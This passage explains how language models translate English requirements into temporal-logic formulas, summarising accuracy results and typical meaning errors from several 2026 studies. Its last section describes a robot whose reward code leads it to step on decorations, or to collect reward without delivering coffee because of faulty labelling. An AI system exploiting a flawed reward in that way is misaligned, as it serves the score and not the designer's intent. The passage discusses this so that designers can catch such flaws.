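A designer can also ask a language model only for the formula and let ordinary software build the machine. The formula must be well formed, which is easy to check automatically. It must also have the same meaning as the original sentence, and most errors now are errors in meaning.

*LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately for four models small enough for an organisation to run on its own computers. The test used 70 pairs of English requirements and LTL formulas, and accepted any formula logically equivalent to the expected one. The researchers then added several aids, including software that blocks ungrammatical output, parser error messages, and a search for similar requirements with known translations to show the model.

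| Model | Well formed, unaided | Correct meaning, unaided | Correct meaning, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 95.7% | 68.5% | 78.6% |
| Mistral Nemo, 12 billion | 51.4% | 31.4% | 67.1% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 10.0% | 7.1% | 40.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini, 4 billion | 47.1% | 24.2% | 64.2% |

Without help, the largest model wrote 67 well-formed formulas out of 70, but only 48 were correct. The other 19, or 28% of the well-formed formulas, had the wrong meaning, and a grammar checker would not have caught them.

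When the researchers put the grammar in the prompt and enforced it as the model wrote, 97.1% of Qwen's formulas were well formed but only 50.0% were correct, fewer than with no aid. Adding the similar examples raised the share of correct formulas to 75.7%.

The examples are also the weak point. On a harder set of 36 requirements, the best version of the system was right 75.0% of the time. Fifteen of the 36 had the same structure as examples in the system's collection, and when the researchers removed those examples, accuracy fell to 50.0%. For comparison, Andresel and colleagues cite results on the same set for nl2spec, an older system that lets users correct the translation of individual phrases. With one language model, nl2spec's accuracy rose from 44.4% for the first translation to 86.1% after corrections, though users had to recognise which phrases were wrong.

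Some of the errors come from ambiguity in English. "Whenever *a* and *b* do not hold, *c* holds eventually" could apply when at least one of *a* and *b* is false, or only when both are. The benchmark accepts the first reading, but without a similar example, the system's translation used the second. When Andresel and colleagues also accepted plausible alternative readings, the score rose from 50.0% to 63.9%.

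Small changes in wording can also cause errors. The best version correctly translated "Every message is eventually delivered" as G(*message* → F *delivered*), but it translated "No message is left undelivered" as G *delivered*, which requires a delivery at every step. The test of rewording used only six sentences, too few to show how often such errors happen.

### Larger models and their mistakes

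In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic through Large Language Models*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six models, most of them larger commercial ones, on 15 requirements from real software documents. Each model translated each requirement five times in separate sessions, and the researchers judged all 450 resulting formulas by hand.

| Model | Correct on a single attempt | At least one of five correct |
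|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 69% | 93% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 87% |

The newest models in the table date from late 2025, and companies have since released stronger ones, so the results may understate what models can do now. The last column covers only 15 requirements, so each one counts for almost seven percentage points.

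The researchers found only two syntax errors in the 450 formulas. The most common errors were leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases), defining a proposition badly (29), and writing a formula that can be true when the requirement is violated (23). Some models combined several conditions into one proposition. Some defined "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful" as separate propositions, so the formula allowed both to be true at once.

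The hardest requirement was neither long nor complicated. It allows manual override of a control except under either of two conditions. GPT-5 mini produced a formula of this form:

G((*automatic* ∧ ¬*e* ∧ ¬*h*) → X *override*),

where *e* and *h* are the two conditions and *override* means that manual override is permitted. The formula permits an override when neither condition holds. But when *e* is true, the part before the arrow is false, so the implication is true whatever follows. The formula therefore never forbids an override, although forbidding it under those conditions was the purpose of the exception. Ruling it out takes a clause such as

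G((*e* ∨ *h*) → ¬*override*).

Only 17% of the translations of this requirement were correct, and four of the six models failed on all five attempts. Three models never correctly translated a rule that only the person who starts a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. Their translations tended to cover one group and omit the other. Asking the same model again does little to correct an error that it repeats on every attempt.

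Agreement between a model's attempts is not a sign of correctness. GPT-5.2 was the most accurate on a single attempt but the least likely to write the same formula twice, partly because it expressed the same meaning in different ways.

Newcomb and Ochoa consider accuracy on a single attempt the most relevant figure for industry, because choosing the right formula among five usually takes someone who knows some temporal logic. They had the models explain each formula in English. They also recommend using software that draws formulas as timelines and checking every implication in a complex requirement by hand. They found the explanations helpful themselves, but that doesn't show whether a non-expert would catch the missing prohibition.

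### Checking for contradictions and asking questions

Software can find some of these mistakes without information about what the designer meant. Andresel and colleagues' system checks whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. In one test, the requirements were that every request must be granted, no request shall be granted, and some request will be made. The model mistranslated the second as "no request is ever made". This contradicts the third, so the software reported a conflict and listed the formulas involved.

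The check found the mistranslation only because of the third requirement. Without it, a system that never receives a request would satisfy the other two formulas, and the software would have reported no problem. A contradiction proves that something is wrong, but most wrong formulas don't contradict anything. For example, F *c* ∧ F *o* is consistent, even though it lets the office robot visit the office before getting the coffee.

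When a sentence has several readings, the designer has to choose one. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks the designer for clarification before translating the sentence into STL. It first checks for a missing time, number or condition, then for phrases with more than one meaning. To decide what to ask about an ambiguous phrase, it writes several candidate STL formulas, translates them back into English and compares them with the original sentence. It repeats each stage until it finds nothing more to clarify.

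Their example is the requirement that during seconds 10 to 150, if signal *x*₁ exceeds 0.2, signal *x*₂ will decrease for the next 30 seconds. The system asks by how much *x*₂ should decrease, and the user answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user answers that they begin the first time *x*₁ exceeds 0.2. Both are good questions, because STL needs exact numbers and intervals. The paper then gives this formula:

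F[10, 150](*x*₁ > 0.2) → G[0, 30](*x*₂ < 0.5).

The formula does not match the clarified sentence. It requires *x*₂ to stay below 0.5, whereas the sentence requires it to fall by 0.5. Its 30 seconds also start at time 0 instead of when *x*₁ exceeds 0.2. If *x*₁ first exceeds 0.2 at second 100, the formula still restricts *x*₂ only during the first 30 seconds. The questions removed the ambiguity from the English, but the translation into a formula then introduced new errors that no clarifying question could have revealed.

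Fang and colleagues report that the system detects vague and ambiguous requirements with 90.9% accuracy, and that it clarified 93.8% of the defective ones in a human evaluation. On two existing sets of requirements, they also report formulas about 14% and 13% more accurate than those of the best earlier system. Clarification seems to help on average, but someone still has to compare the finished formula with the intended behaviour. PICK is used at that later stage, when people see example sequences and answer questions about what the formulas allow.

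### What a person has to check

Suppose the office robot's designer asks a language model for reward code and gets a reasonable-looking function that gives a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and subtracts 0.1 for stepping on a decoration. With γ = 0.99, a route that crosses a decoration on step 10 and delivers on step 20 has a discounted return of about 0.73. A clean route that delivers on step 35 has a return of about 0.71, so the optimal robot steps on the decoration. If the clean route took only 30 steps, its return would be about 0.75 and the robot would go around.

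The code alone doesn't show this, because it depends on the length of the routes. The designer has to train an agent or compute the optimal policy in enough different buildings and measure everything that matters. If the measurements leave out the decorations, the robot's score will look excellent even if it damages them.

If the designer asks for a formula instead, a prohibition on decorations is a separate clause, G ¬*d*, so the designer can see before any training if it is missing. An error in the order of events, as in F *c* ∧ F *o*, is harder to notice, but one short sequence, {*o*} followed by {*c*}, exposes it. The designer can judge that sequence without training a robot, and software can produce it if another candidate formula gets the order right. This kind of test is an advantage of asking for a formula, because people tend to approve faulty specifications when they only read them.

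A reward machine needs more checking than a formula when a model writes all of it. The designer has to look for missing transitions, such as the one for a dropped key, and for rewards that encourage detours or loops. The labelling code can also be wrong. If it counts the robot as being at the coffee whenever it is within two squares, the robot will turn back two squares early, deliver nothing and still receive a reward of 1. The automaton is still correct and every sequence of labels will look right, so the designer can find this error only by comparing the labels with where the robot actually was.
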